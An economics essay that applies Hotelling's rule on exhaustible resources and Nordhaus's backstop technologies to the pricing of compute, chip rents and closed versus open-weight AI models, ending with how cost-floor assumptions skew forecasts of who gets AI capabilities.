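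## Hotelling's rule and the price of scarce resources

The best AI models sell above cost because few companies can train one. The American economist Harold Hotelling's *The Economics of Exhaustible Resources* (1931) predicts that oil, copper and other exhaustible resources will sell above cost even when thousands of small sellers compete.

### Why competing owners charge more than cost

The owner of a mine can extract a tonne of metal today or leave it in the ground. If extraction costs $20 and the metal sells for $30, selling now brings in $10, which grows to $10.50 in a year at 5% interest. If the owner expects next year's price to be $31, waiting brings in $11 and is the better choice. Other owners reach the same conclusion and hold back too, which raises today's price until waiting no longer pays. If they expect the price to stay at $30, they all want to sell at once, and today's price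 falls. Owners are content to sell some metal now and some later only if the price minus the extraction cost grows at the rate of interest:

P(t) − c = (P(0) − c) × e^(rt)

Here P(t) is the price after t years, c the extraction cost and r the interest rate. The difference between price and cost is the scarcity rent. With a starting price of $30, the rule gives this path:

| Year | Extraction cost | Scarcity rent | Price | Yearly price growth |
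|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 | $10.00 | $30.00 | 1.7% |
| 20 | $20 | $27.18 | $47.18 | 2.9% |
| 40 | $20 | $73.89 | $93.89 | 3.9% |

No seller has any market power and nobody is short of mining equipment, yet the price ends up at 4.7 times the cost.

According to *Why wait?* (2026), Hotelling's rule determines how fast the rent grows, and the size of the stock determines how high the rent is. In a simple example, customers will want a metal for only two more years. They buy 100 − P tonnes a year at a price of P dollars a tonne, extraction costs $20 a tonne, and the interest rate is 10%.

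| Tonnes in the ground | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $48.57 | $51.43 |
| 130 | $34.29 | $35.71 |
| 160 or more | $20.00 | $20.00 |

With 160 tonnes, the mines have enough in both years for everyone who will pay the extraction cost, so there is no rent. With 100 tonnes, the price is more than twice the cost. If prospectors find another 30 tonnes before any sales, the price drops by 29% at once, although extraction is no cheaper.

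*A note on the logical inconsistency of the Hotelling Rule* (Khabarov, Smirnov and Obersteiner, 2023) argues that the simple models don't imply the rule, and that economists should treat it as an assumption. Forecasters can set this dispute aside, because a forecast depends on whether prices behave as the rule predicts.

### A century of prices without the predicted rise

Economists took little notice of Hotelling's rule until the 1970s. Gaudet (2007) reports in *Natural resource economics under the rule of Hotelling* that the Economic Journal had rejected Hotelling's paper because its mathematics was too difficult. Barnett and Morse's *Scarcity and Growth* (1963), the first systematic study of long-run resource prices, mentioned him only in passing. According to the literature survey *Depletable Resources*, the study tracked relative resource prices and unit extraction costs from 1870 to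 1957 to see whether resources were becoming scarcer, and found no overall upward trend in either, except in forestry.

Gaudet looked at the US prices of ten minerals and fuels, in series that begin between 1870 and 1920 and end in 2004. Prices changed a lot from year to year, but the average yearly change was not significantly different from zero for any of the ten. This is weaker evidence against a rising trend than it looks, because the yearly changes varied so much. If they have a standard deviation of 20%, the average of 134 of them has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, so a true rise of 1.7% a year, as in the first row of the table above, would be hard to distinguish from no rise.

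The Minneapolis Fed's *The Optimal Extraction of Exhaustible Resources* (2014) reports that the prices of lead, coal and gold have risen by only 0.07% to 0.16% a year since 1650, after inflation. Tin rose fastest of eleven commodities, at 0.71% a year, while US Treasury securities returned an average of 1.14% a year in the twentieth century.

Falling extraction costs could in principle reconcile flat prices with a growing rent, so the Minneapolis Fed's economists calculated how far costs would have had to fall. They assumed that cost made up 90% of the initial price. For a metal that always sells for $100, the rent would then start at $10 and, at 4% interest, reach $100 after 59 years. After that, the extraction cost would have to be negative. The economists got negative costs for their price index at interest rates of both 1% and 4%. They suspect the problem is their assumption that the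 cost of a unit doesn't depend on how fast owners extract or how much is left.

Schmidt (1988), in *Hotelling's Rule Repealed?*, tested a different prediction of the rule, that if extraction costs little, prices should grow one percentage point faster when the interest rate rises by one point. For copper, iron, lead, zinc and oil between 1870 and 1986, the estimated effect was negative and not significantly different from zero. But the unexplained price swings were so large that Schmidt could not statistically reject the rule either.

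Even the direction of a price trend can depend on how researchers adjust for inflation. Livernois (2009), in *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule*, cites a study of copper from 1870 to 2000. The real price fell when the researchers used the usual price index, but rose when they corrected the index for overstating inflation.

### Why flat prices don't refute the rule

The rule describes the rent, but the tests so far used market prices, which also include the extraction cost. If that cost falls by a steady percentage each year, the price combines a falling cost with a rising rent. For example, if extraction costs $28 and gets 2% cheaper each year, while the rent starts at $2 and grows at 5%, the price falls from $30 to about $24 over 25 years and takes about another 20 to get back to $30. An analyst with 25 years of data would see a steady decline and reject a rule that had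 held exactly throughout. Gaudet points out that the rent must eventually outgrow the cost, so this explanation can't account for prices that stay flat forever.

Discoveries can delay the upturn much longer. World proven oil reserves rose from 104 billion barrels in 1950 to 1,002 billion in 1990, according to figures reproduced in *Depletable Resources*. Of the ten resources listed there, only tin's reserves fell. According to Livernois, the US Geological Survey thought in 1987 that there was at most a 5% chance that 222 billion barrels of oil remained for companies to find and develop. Yet about two decades later, the world had produced another 478 billion barrels and still had proven reserves of more than 1,000 billion.

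Livernois simulated a price that followed the rule over 100 periods, with falling costs, four unexpected discoveries and small random shocks. In the first 50 or 60 periods, he writes, a statistician would struggle to find any sign of the rule. The theory can therefore survive data that seem to contradict it, but if almost any half-century of prices is compatible with the rule, it gives forecasters very little guidance about the next.

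### Testing the rent itself

A better test would measure the rent directly. Mining companies don't report it, so researchers usually estimate each mine's costs and subtract them from the price. This structural test avoids confusing cost with rent, but when its results contradict the rule, either the rule or the estimated cost function could be wrong.

Test results have been mostly unfavourable to Hotelling's rule. Livernois describes a study of monthly data from one underground mine, in which the rent should have grown at a positive rate of interest but the estimated rate was negative. Data on fourteen Canadian copper mines also contradicted the rule. Slade and Thille re-examined the same mines in 1997 and allowed for risk, since an investor may accept a lower return on an asset that does well when others do badly. They could no longer reject the rule, but they warned that their test had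 little statistical power.

For Canadian nickel, the scarcity rent was no more than 5% of the metal's value. That makes sense because known reserves in the 1970s were about 70 times yearly extraction, and at 4% interest, a dollar of rent 70 years from now is worth 6 cents today. Nickel sold for much more than it cost to produce, but a later study attributed most of the gap to the market power of the dominant producer, Inco. A forecaster who mistook that gap for scarcity rent would have expected it to grow at the rate of interest, but it depended on how long Inco could keep competitors out.

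The rule did best for timber. Logging companies in the US Pacific Northwest bid at public auctions for the right to cut forests several hundred years old, which are in effect exhaustible. A winning bid is what a company will pay for the wood before cutting it, so it measures the rent almost directly. Livernois and two colleagues found that these bids implied an interest rate of 8.6%, which is plausible, though again the test was weak because bids were so volatile. Livernois adds that estimates of the amount and quality of the remaining timber probably changed little over the period, whereas mining companies keep revising their estimates of what is underground.

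He concludes that scarcity rent may have been the least important influence on resource prices so far, and that nothing in the price record contradicts the rule. Both can be true, because owners may well compare selling now with selling later, as Hotelling assumed, while new technology, new deposits and market power move the price far more than their choice of when to sell.

### Texas oil wells

Hotelling's theory also predicts that owners will stop selling and wait if the rent is going to grow faster than the interest rate, but this turned out to be wrong for Texas oil producers. In 1998 and 1999 they kept their wells running even though the oil price was very low and futures prices implied that it would rise faster than the interest rate.

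Anderson, Kellogg and Salant (2018), in *Hotelling under Pressure*, found that output from existing Texas wells did not respond to oil prices, while drilling activity and drilling costs responded strongly. *Oil Prices and Production* (2014), the NBER's summary of an earlier version, gives the period as 1990 to 2007 and adds that output from existing wells did not respond to expected future prices either. A well's output depends on underground pressure, which is high at first and declines as the oil comes out.

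Pressure matters because an owner who holds oil back can't sell it all when the price peaks. For example, an owner might have a well that costs nothing to run and can yield at most 10% of its remaining oil each year. The owner could sell 100 barrels today at $12, but expects a price of $15 from next year onwards, and the interest rate is 5%.

| Choice | Value today |
|---|---|
| Sell 100 barrels now | $1,200 |
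| Wait, if all 100 could be sold next year | $1,429 |
| Wait, with the oil coming out at 10% a year | $1,000 |

In the last case the owner gets 10 of the held-back barrels next year, 9 the year after, 8.1 the year after that, and so on, so pumping at full speed is better even though the price is about to rise by a quarter. Owners keep wells open because running costs are low, as they did in the slump of 2014 to 2016, and they don't slow them down because of the pressure limit.

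Anderson and colleagues therefore applied Hotelling's rule to the decision to drill a well rather than the decision to extract a barrel. The owner of an undrilled site can wait without losing anything, so the rule applies to the revenue from a new well minus the cost of drilling it. Their version also allows for a price that everyone expects to fall, which the original rule with constant costs does not. After a surge in demand, the price, drilling and rig rents all jump, and people may then expect the price to fall as the new wells start producing. This version describes how an oil region behaves much better, but it still takes the number of sites and the growth of demand as given, so it does not make the price in ten years any easier to predict.

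### Why compute is not an exhaustible resource

Hotelling's argument starts from the fact that an owner who leaves oil in the ground still has it. Compute can't be saved this way, because an hour that a chip sits idle is lost. Factories are also making more chips. For these reasons, Hotelling's argument doesn't carry over to compute, although CME Group, which plans to sell futures on chip rents, has called compute the new oil of the twenty-first century, according to 杨 in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*.

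Schmidt cites a definition under which a resource is exhaustible if using it reduces a finite stock of future uses. Oil is exhaustible in this sense, but carefully farmed land is not, because it can yield crops indefinitely. A chip is more like land than oil, since using it today leaves it available tomorrow. The rent of land rises and falls with demand and need not grow at the rate of interest.

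In Gaudet's account of asset returns, an asset can pay its owner through the services it yields, changes in its physical condition, or a rise in its value. Ore in the ground yields no services, so its value has to rise. The $40,000 machine from the earlier examples, rented at its full cost, earns $12,619 in its first year after electricity and operation. An investor who wants 10% will hold it even if its value falls to $31,381 by the end of that year. Hotelling's comparison between holding and selling thus predicts a rising price for ore and a falling one for the machine.

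Unlike chip-hours, chips can be stored. Xing notes that the price of an H100 rose from about $25,000 to over $40,000 in the 2023 shortage and that speculators hoarded the chips. But Xing puts the interval between chip generations at 18 to 24 months, so newer chips will soon outperform the hoarded ones.

Chips wear out, and they would meet Schmidt's definition if use were what ended their working lives, because each hour of use would then leave fewer for later. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that computing hardware loses value faster than other capital because of both obsolescence and failures. To the extent that obsolescence comes first, an owner who switches a chip off to save its hours will be left with unused hours on a chip that nobody wants.

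### Grid connections, chip factories and export limits

Some of what AI needs is harder to expand than the number of chips, but a fixed supply alone doesn't guarantee a lasting rent. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) shows this with two simulated economies. In the first, producers combine a fixed stock of compute with other inputs, and customers want a fixed amount of output. As technology improves, the rent on compute falls from 64.28 to almost nothing. In the second, compute puts a hard limit on output, customers always want more than the limit allows, and the rent rises from 445.50 to 606.53. The units are arbitrary, and the numbers are not estimates of anything real. Compute earns a lasting rent only if customers still want more output than the available compute can produce after software has raised what each chip can do.

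Grid connections are a plausible limit of this kind. *Locational Marginal Pricing of Compute* (2026) derives the price of serving an AI request as the sum of three charges: energy at the local price, the data centre's power limit, and scarce chips. The power limit charge applies only when the limit binds. A data centre using 90 of its 100 megawatts would pay nothing for another megawatt of capacity, while one using all 100 and turning customers away might pay a great deal.

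But using 100 megawatts today leaves 100 megawatts for tomorrow, so a connection also resembles land. Hotelling's rule would apply if the grid company instead sold a fixed total of electricity that the buyer could use at any time. An approved connection on which nobody has built yet is closer to an undrilled oil site, because its holder can choose when to build. Even then, the comparison holds only if the right does not expire and the grid company cannot approve many more connections while the holder waits.

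Factories for advanced chips are also slow to expand. In GATE, the cost of adding compute rises more than proportionally with the speed of expansion, partly because the supply chain needs specialised equipment and materials. Chips in the model are therefore expensive while the industry is growing fast and cheaper once growth slows, so the rent is temporary. The rent would grow at the rate of interest only if the total number of chips the world could ever make were fixed, for example because an irreplaceable material was running out.

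The closest match to Hotelling's model may be a country that can no longer import advanced chips. Its companies share a stock they cannot replenish, and the old chips become obsolete more slowly because no better ones arrive. But the chips would also have to wear out from use rather than age, or owners would have no reason to save hours. Smuggling, domestic production and renting chips abroad would all have to be negligible. And owners would have to expect the restrictions to last, because news that imports might resume would lower the rent just as an oil discovery does. Under these conditions, companies would ration chip-hours as mine owners ration ore. If any condition fails, owners do best to run every chip now, and a chip's rent depends on current demand.

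### Forecasts built on one equation

Forecasters have tried to predict the oil price from Hotelling's rule alone. According to Schmidt, after the price jumps of 1973–74 and 1979–80 they routinely assumed that the price would rise at the rate of interest. By 1988 the second jump had reversed. *A century of misunderstanding of a key tool in the economics of natural resources*, on climatechange.ie, summarises archival research which found that Hotelling had not designed his rule to investigate energy markets.

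Schmidt thought such models would keep predicting prices that were too high, because their builders underestimated how strongly technology and exploration respond when a resource seems scarce. Solar modellers made a similar mistake with their floor costs. Both groups assumed a number was fixed when people had a strong incentive to change it, and high prices strengthened that incentive.

Applying the rule to compute would produce similar errors. In October 2026 the average H100 rented for $2.74 an hour, $1.57 above SemiAnalysis's estimate of its full cost. If that $1.57 were the rent on an exhaustible resource, at 10% interest it would grow to $2.53 in five years, and an H100 would cost $3.70 an hour to rent. If it comes from a shortage that new data centres will end, the hourly price should fall to $1.17 or lower, since newer chips will compete with the H100. The two forecasts differ by a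 factor of at least three. Which is right depends on why supply is short and how long it will take to expand. The lower forecast is much more likely, because factories can make chips in ever larger numbers.

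## Substitutes as a price ceiling: backstop technologies and open-weight models

Under Hotelling's rule, the scarcity rent on a resource keeps growing until buyers switch to a substitute. Nordhaus (1973), in *The Allocation of Energy Resources*, showed how that substitute affects the price long before anyone uses it. He called it a backstop technology, a set of processes, possibly expensive, that can meet all demand from a virtually infinite resource. By his estimate, the fuel that was then economical to recover would power cars for perhaps 70 years, while electricity from breeder reactors, which turn abundant uranium into nuclear fuel, would power them for about 100 million years.

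### How a substitute sets today's price

In this model, production cost sets a ceiling and not a floor. If anyone can make unlimited synthetic oil for $60 a barrel, nobody will pay more than $60 for the natural kind. The price reaches $60 on the day the cheap oil runs out, and Hotelling's rule then gives the earlier prices. With an extraction cost z, a backstop cost B, an interest rate r and a switch T years from now, the price in year t is

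P(t) = z + (B − z) × e^(−r(T − t))

Suppose oil costs $10 a barrel to extract, the interest rate is 5%, and the world has 3 billion barrels and burns 100 million a year. The switch to the backstop technology is then 30 years away.

| Year | Extraction cost | Scarcity rent | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 | $11.16 | $21.16 |
| 10 | $10 | $18.39 | $28.39 |
| 20 | $10 | $30.33 | $40.33 |
| 30 | $10 | $50.00 | $60.00 |

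After year 30 everyone uses the substitute and the price stays at $60. An analyst who calculated a floor of $10 from the extraction cost would be right that the price never falls below it, but the price starts at twice that floor and ends at six times it.

Today's price depends heavily on guesses about the distant future:

| Change to the example | Price today |
|---|---|
| None | $21.16 |
| The substitute costs $30 | $14.46 |
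| The substitute costs $100 | $30.08 |
| There is twice as much oil, so the switch is 60 years away | $12.49 |

The date of the switch to the backstop has the strongest effect on the resource's price. Nordhaus describes a resource that costs nothing to extract and sells for a tenth of the backstop's cost. Doubling the time to the switch cuts its price to a hundredth of that cost. He also warned that the price rise can take people by surprise. At 10% interest, a price that starts out as 5% scarcity rent rises by only 8% in the first decade but by 76% in the fourth.

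Nordhaus then applied the method to the energy supply of the non-communist world, with nuclear power as the final backstop. *A retrospective on The Allocation of Energy Resource by William D. Nordhaus* (Koundouri, Reppas and Souliotis, 2015) notes that his calculated prices were not far from market prices, except for petroleum products and coal, which are large exceptions. The energy economist Verbruggen calls the choice of nuclear power as the backstop unfounded. Nordhaus expected breeder reactors to produce electricity for about 40% more than oil-fired plants, but nuclear power has since become more expensive. He left out solar power because solar generating equipment cost perhaps a hundred times as much as conventional equipment.

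### Oil shale and synthetic fuel

In the 1970s the most discussed substitutes for imported oil were liquid fuel from coal and oil from oil shale, a rock whose solid organic matter turns into oil when heated. The American shale boom came from a different rock that already contains liquid oil. Nordhaus estimated oil from rich oil shale at $5.58 a barrel and liquefied coal at $7.62, in 1970 dollars.

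Consumer prices rose by about three-quarters by late 1978, so $5.58 became equivalent to roughly $10. An MIT study, *Shale oil*, then put the cost at $18 to $28, with a 20% chance that it would be lower and a 20% chance that it would be higher. The MIT range is higher partly because it includes upgrading the oil until a refinery can use it. In *Constraints on the Commercialization of Oil Shale*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Merrow (1978) estimated that oil from oil shale would cost about 50% more than the world oil price. That price was about $14 a barrel that year, so his estimate comes to about $21.

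Three years later oil sold for about $36 a barrel. Oil shale would have been profitable at that price if its cost had stayed at Merrow's estimate, even allowing for inflation. But *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) reported that cost estimates for synthetic fuels had climbed rapidly for a decade, after inflation, and that nobody yet knew whether the fuels would cost $30 to $50 a barrel or $80 to $100.

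Some of the increase may have come from costs that follow the oil price, such as drilling costs. Merrow and his co-authors found a different main cause in their 1981 report, which used confidential data from 34 companies on 44 plants. Most of the variation in the underestimates depended on how new the technology was, how complex the plant was, and how much the planners knew about the site and the project when they made the estimate. Inflation, new regulations and bad weather were not the main reasons. More than half of the plants also missed their production targets in the second six months after start-up. An earlier RAND review had looked at ten energy projects that used new processes. All ten had revised their cost estimates sharply upward, and three of the four that were built performed poorly.

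High oil prices in later decades didn't make oil shale a commercial success either. When oil was above $60 a barrel in the 2000s, RAND's *Gauging the Prospects of a U.S. Oil Shale Industry* still called the prospects unclear. Shell closed its Colorado pilot project in 2013 after 31 years, although oil was near record prices, according to Resilience's *Geology beats technology* (2013). Shell said it had better opportunities elsewhere.

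These estimates would have set the price ceiling too low for oil shale and far too high for solar power. That fits what Gambhir and colleagues found, that small, mass-produced units tend to have fast learning. A cost estimate for a substitute is most trustworthy when somebody is already selling it in quantity.

### Pricing just below the substitute

A seller with market power can keep buyers from switching by charging slightly less than the substitute costs, a strategy economists call limit pricing. Suppose an oil cartel's costs are $10 a barrel, its customers would pay up to $100, and a substitute costs $60. At $59 the cartel keeps every customer and earns $49 a barrel. If researchers then cut the cost of the substitute to $45, the cartel has to charge $44 to keep its customers. The price has fallen by $15 without any of the substitute being sold, so a forecaster can't tell from a substitute's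 market share whether it is holding the price down.

*Putting OPEC out of business* (Jaakkola, 2017) models an oil-importing country that pays for research to make a substitute cheaper, and a cartel that responds. The oil price rises at first, then falls when the cartel has to deter unconventional oil such as shale. Jaakkola notes that this resembles the oil price collapse that began in 2014.

Deterrence works best before rival plants exist, because investors keep running finished plants at any price above cash cost. Investors who fear a price cut want a price above full cost before they build. The margin of a third in the example from Dixit's equations would put the ceiling at $80 for a substitute that costs $60.

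### Open-weight models as the backstop

Open-weight models are the nearest thing to a backstop for closed models, whose developers keep the parameters secret. Using a published model doesn't deplete it, and many companies sell access at prices close to cost. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, counted 16 providers for DeepSeek-V3, compared with two for OpenAI's GPT-5 (OpenAI and its partner Microsoft).

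Closed models cost far more than open models with the same test scores, which could not happen if buyers cared only about scores and price. Demirer and colleagues compared 152 models on OpenRouter and estimated that open models were about 87% cheaper than closed ones with the same score on their index. The estimate ranges from 85% to 91% depending on which other features they held constant, such as the length of text a model can handle. Nagle and Yue used a different measure, which weighted models by use from May to September 2025, and found open models 84% cheaper.

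Most buyers paid the higher price anyway. Open models handled 21% of the tokens in Nagle and Yue's data but earned 4% of the revenue. Demirer and colleagues write in their introduction that open models' share of tokens stayed below 30%, but in their detailed figures it rises from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August and falls back to 25% in December. They attribute the drop to popular closed models from xAI, especially the cheap Grok Code Fast 1.

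Closed developers' prices are six to ten times those of open models, so this isn't limit pricing. A closed developer trying to deter open models would price slightly below them. xAI's cheap model comes closer to limit pricing, but Demirer and colleagues found that its release did not immediately take customers from other models. Open models' share may have fallen mostly because xAI attracted new use.

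Nagle and Yue also found that in the first half of 2024, an open model took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model's score on the GPQA science questions. A year later the average was 13 weeks. In Nordhaus's terms, the switch date for a given score is now about three months away. But compute can't be saved for that date, so the price does not climb towards the ceiling as the price of oil does in his model. It stays at the launch price, and customers can choose whether to switch when the substitute arrives.

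Nagle and Yue estimated how much buyers could save by switching from closed to open models. They looked for cases where buyers used a closed model although an open one was both cheaper and better on the tests. Moving all of that use to the open models would have cut average prices by more than 70%. Scaled up to the whole market, which they put at $35.1 billion for 2025, the saving would have been $24.8 billion. The scaling is rough, since OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market, and their other methods gave $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. They also caution that buyers may have had good reasons for their choice that test scores miss, in which case part of the $24.8 billion is money customers willingly paid for something else.

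### Why customers pay more than the ceiling

Customers who pay more for closed models are partly paying for a higher success rate. Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model, on 1 December 2026. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%.

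Whether Ergo is a substitute depends on what a failure costs. Suppose a task costs $0.10 with Ergo and $1.00 with Opus. The buyer's total cost is the price plus the chance of failure times the cost of a failure, such as an engineer's time to find and repair the mistake. The most that a closed seller can charge is then

highest closed price = open price + difference in success rate × cost of a failure

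| Cost of a failure | Total cost with Ergo | Total cost with Opus | Highest price for Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.45 | $1.15 | $0.30 |
| $20 | $7.10 | $4.00 | $4.10 |
| $100 | $35.10 | $16.00 | $20.10 |

The same open model sets a price ceiling of $0.30 for one customer and $20.10 for another. Ergo is the better choice only when a failure costs less than $4.50.

Customers who can detect failures cheaply can also try Ergo first and pay for Opus only when Ergo fails. If automatic tests catch every mistake, this costs an average of $0.45 a task ($0.10 plus 35% of $1.00) and should complete at least as many tasks as Opus alone. Anthropic's revenue from such a customer falls by 65%, even though the price of Opus hasn't changed.

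Trust also affects the choice between open and closed models. Nagle and Yue list brand loyalty and aversion to foreign models among the likely reasons for staying with closed models, and many of the strongest open models are Chinese. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, a newsletter essay by whoisnnamdi, adds customer support and data-retention rules. It concludes that brand affects prices more than intelligence does, because the intelligence index score alone explains only 10% of the variation in prices in Demirer and colleagues' data, while adding the developer's identity raises the explained share from 46% to 59%. This overstates the case, because adding many variables to a regression always raises the explained share, and a developer's identity also reflects real differences in quality that the index misses.

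Buyers react little to price, which is a stronger sign of weak competition. When several companies sell access to the same model, a small price cut should attract most of the customers. Demirer and colleagues estimated that a 10% price cut increases the number of tokens a provider sells by only slightly more than 10%. These are short-run estimates, and buyers may react more over months.

To switch models, a company also has to rewrite its prompts, test the results and get approval for a new supplier. Suppose this costs $15,000. A company that spends $2,000 a month on a closed model and could pay $200 for an open one recovers the cost in a little over eight months, by which time both models may be out of date. With the same 90% saving, a company that spends $200,000 a month recovers it in under three days. By mid-2025, half the firms in Demirer and colleagues' data from Microsoft's cloud used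 only one model in any given month, and most of the others gave more than 90% of their use to a single model.

In Smolin's model, as TSE summarises it, a closed seller's best response to a cheap open model is to cut prices for customers who place a middling value on AI. Those who value it least will switch to the open model whatever the seller does, and those who value it most will stay. Prices of mid-range closed models would then fall after a strong open release, while the price of the best model would hardly move.

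### Wages as a ceiling on chip rents

Open-weight models can limit a developer's markup, but they can't limit chip rents, because they run on chips too. A chip shortage therefore raises the price ceiling they set. If an open model generates 3 million tokens an hour on one chip, a million tokens cost $0.67 when the chip rents for $2.00 an hour and $1.00 when it rents for $3.00.

The substitute for the chips themselves is human labour. A company won't pay more to have AI do a job than it would pay a person, which gives a limit for the rent:

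highest rent = (cost of the person's time − cost of checking the AI's work) ÷ chip-hours per finished job

Suppose a software engineer paid $120 an hour, the rate Ord used, needs two hours to do a job and 15 minutes to check an AI's version. The AI then replaces $240 of work with $30 of checking, so it is worth $210 per job to the buyer.

| Chip-hours per finished job | Highest rent per chip-hour |
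|---|---|
| 100 | $2.10 |
| 20 | $10.50 |
| 5 | $42.00 |

If the job takes 100 chip-hours, it barely covers the example machine's full cost of $2.08. As software improves, the same chip replaces more paid work, which raises the price ceiling to 20 times the full cost.

Economists disagree about whether rents could stay near such levels. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economist Noah Smith argued that computing power will remain limited, so using a chip for one job means not using it for another. Even if AI were better than people at everything, companies would use it where its advantage is greatest and hire people for the rest. If he is right, the most valuable uses could keep rents far above the cost of chips for a long time, and people would remain well paid.

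Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) models an economy in which AI can do all economically valuable work and computing power keeps growing. Wages then converge to the value of the computing power needed to do a person's work. This reverses the ceiling, because the cost of chips limits what people can earn. If the job in the table needs five chip-hours and chips rent for $2.08 an hour, AI does it for $10.40, and an engineer who needs two hours can't charge more than about $5.20 an hour.

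Smith and Restrepo disagree mostly about whether chips stay scarce. Smith's argument depends on a lasting limit on computing power, while Restrepo's result depends on the supply continuing to expand. Since factories can keep making more chips, Restrepo's assumption looks more realistic over decades, but not necessarily over the next few years. The wage can also change, unlike the constant cost of Nordhaus's backstop. If AI halved engineers' pay, the highest rent in the 20-hour case would drop from $10.50 to $5.25.

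The average H100 rented for $2.74 in October 2026, far below this ceiling. The least valuable use that still gets a chip sets the rent, so rents would approach $42 only if jobs as valuable as this one filled nearly every chip. That could happen if AI takes over a large share of skilled work before chip production catches up. A forecaster who expects this should not assume that rents will return to cost on the usual schedule.

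### How policy changes the cost of a substitute

Governments can make a substitute cheaper, as the importing country does in Jaakkola's model, though spending doesn't always achieve this. The US government spent about $4.5 billion on synthetic fuel pilot plants that produced very little useful fuel. Governments can also make a substitute more expensive or delay it, and recent American policy on AI may do this to Chinese open-weight models.

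Since 19 November 2026 a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had used such data centres abroad to run Nvidia chips without importing them. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

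Customers elsewhere can still download existing open models and run them on their own chips for the same price, but the rule affects how soon better ones appear. In the Ergo example, a customer for whom a failure costs $20 would pay up to $4.10 a task for Opus. If an open model that passes 75% of the tasks came out at the same $0.10, that customer's limit would fall to $2.10. Until such a model appears, a closed seller can keep charging up to $4.10. American open models could fill the gap, but The Rundown AI reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests.

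Another dispute concerns distillation, training a model on the output of a stronger one. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The practice is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. An unnamed US official called it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

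Every answer that closed developers sell can help to train a substitute for their model through distillation. Oil producers never had this problem, because selling oil doesn't help anyone make synthetic fuel. If the US official is right, effective limits on distillation would lengthen the 13 weeks that open models need to catch up, and closed developers could keep their markups for longer. If distillation is only one factor among several, the same limits would change prices much less.

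## What errors in the floor do to forecasts of who gets AI capabilities

Forecasters use prices to estimate when a capability will reach people who can't afford it today. They choose a task, find its present cost, assume a yearly rate of decline and pick a budget. If the cost falls by a factor of d every year, a task that now costs C comes within a budget B after

years until affordable = log(C ÷ B) ÷ log(d)

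Suppose an AI agent can search a large program for security flaws for $50,000, and a forecaster wants to know when someone with $50 could buy the same search. The price would have to fall a thousandfold. Gundlach and colleagues give a range of fivefold to tenfold a year for the fall in the price of a fixed capability. The drop would take about 4.3 years at the slower rate and three years at the faster one.

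Suppose the forecaster also believes in a cost floor. The search uses a billion tokens at $50 per million, and an analyst concludes from chip and electricity costs that a million tokens will never cost less than $0.50. The forecaster infers that the search will always cost at least $500, so someone with $50 will never be able to buy it. But if a later model needs only 100 million tokens for the same search, the search would cost $50 even at the analyst's minimum price.

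| Assumption | Wait if cost falls tenfold a year | Wait if cost falls fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| No floor | 3.0 years | 4.3 years |
| Chip rents double and stay there | 3.3 years | 4.7 years |
| Chip rents double every year | 4.3 years | 7.5 years |
| Floor of $500 | Never | Never |

Doubling chip rents delays access by only four to five months, even if rent is the whole cost of the search. The 38% rise in H100 rents between October 2025 and March 2026 would have delayed it by about two months. Misjudging today's cost or the buyer's budget by a factor of two also moves the forecast date by four to five months. An error in the floor matters far more, because it changes the forecast from access in a few years to no access at all.

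As in the solar models, a floor can also distort the forecast for people who can pay more than the floor. If only the part of the cost above $500 falls tenfold a year, a buyer with $1,000 waits 2.0 years, compared with 1.7 if the whole cost fell at that rate.

These estimates assume that the decline continues. For science questions, the 90% confidence interval in Gundlach and colleagues' data is 2.4-fold to 11.5-fold a year, so the $50 buyer would wait between 2.8 and 7.9 years. If the cost fell tenfold in the first year and only twofold a year after that, the wait would be 7.6 years. A forecaster who doubts the rate of decline should therefore use a slower rate, which gives a later date, rather than assume a floor, which gives no date.

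Some tasks do have a floor. If an experiment designed by AI needs $500 of laboratory materials, no improvement in AI will bring its total cost down to $50.

### Wider access and better performance

Falling costs help people with small and large budgets differently. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguished an access effect from a performance effect, adapting the idea from a 2020 paper by Tucker and colleagues on training with less data. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys better performance.

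Pilz and colleagues wrote about the cost of training, which fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021 for an image classifier with 93% accuracy on a standard test. Falling prices for using a model likewise let more people buy a given capability and let each buyer get more for the same money. If prices fall tenfold a year for three years, someone with $50 can buy the security search, and a company with $50,000 can buy work that would cost $50 million today. A forecast that wrongly assumes a floor of $500 a search would miss both effects, because the person with $50 could not buy a search and the company could buy only 100 searches instead of 1,000.

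In one model of how AI capabilities spread, the developers that spend most on computing discover each new capability, companies with moderate budgets reach it later, and individuals and academic researchers reach it last. By then the biggest spenders have moved on to newer capabilities, so access can widen for years without closing the gap between them and everyone else. In practice the gap may grow, because the largest developers have raised their spending faster than anyone else and increasingly keep their technical advances secret.

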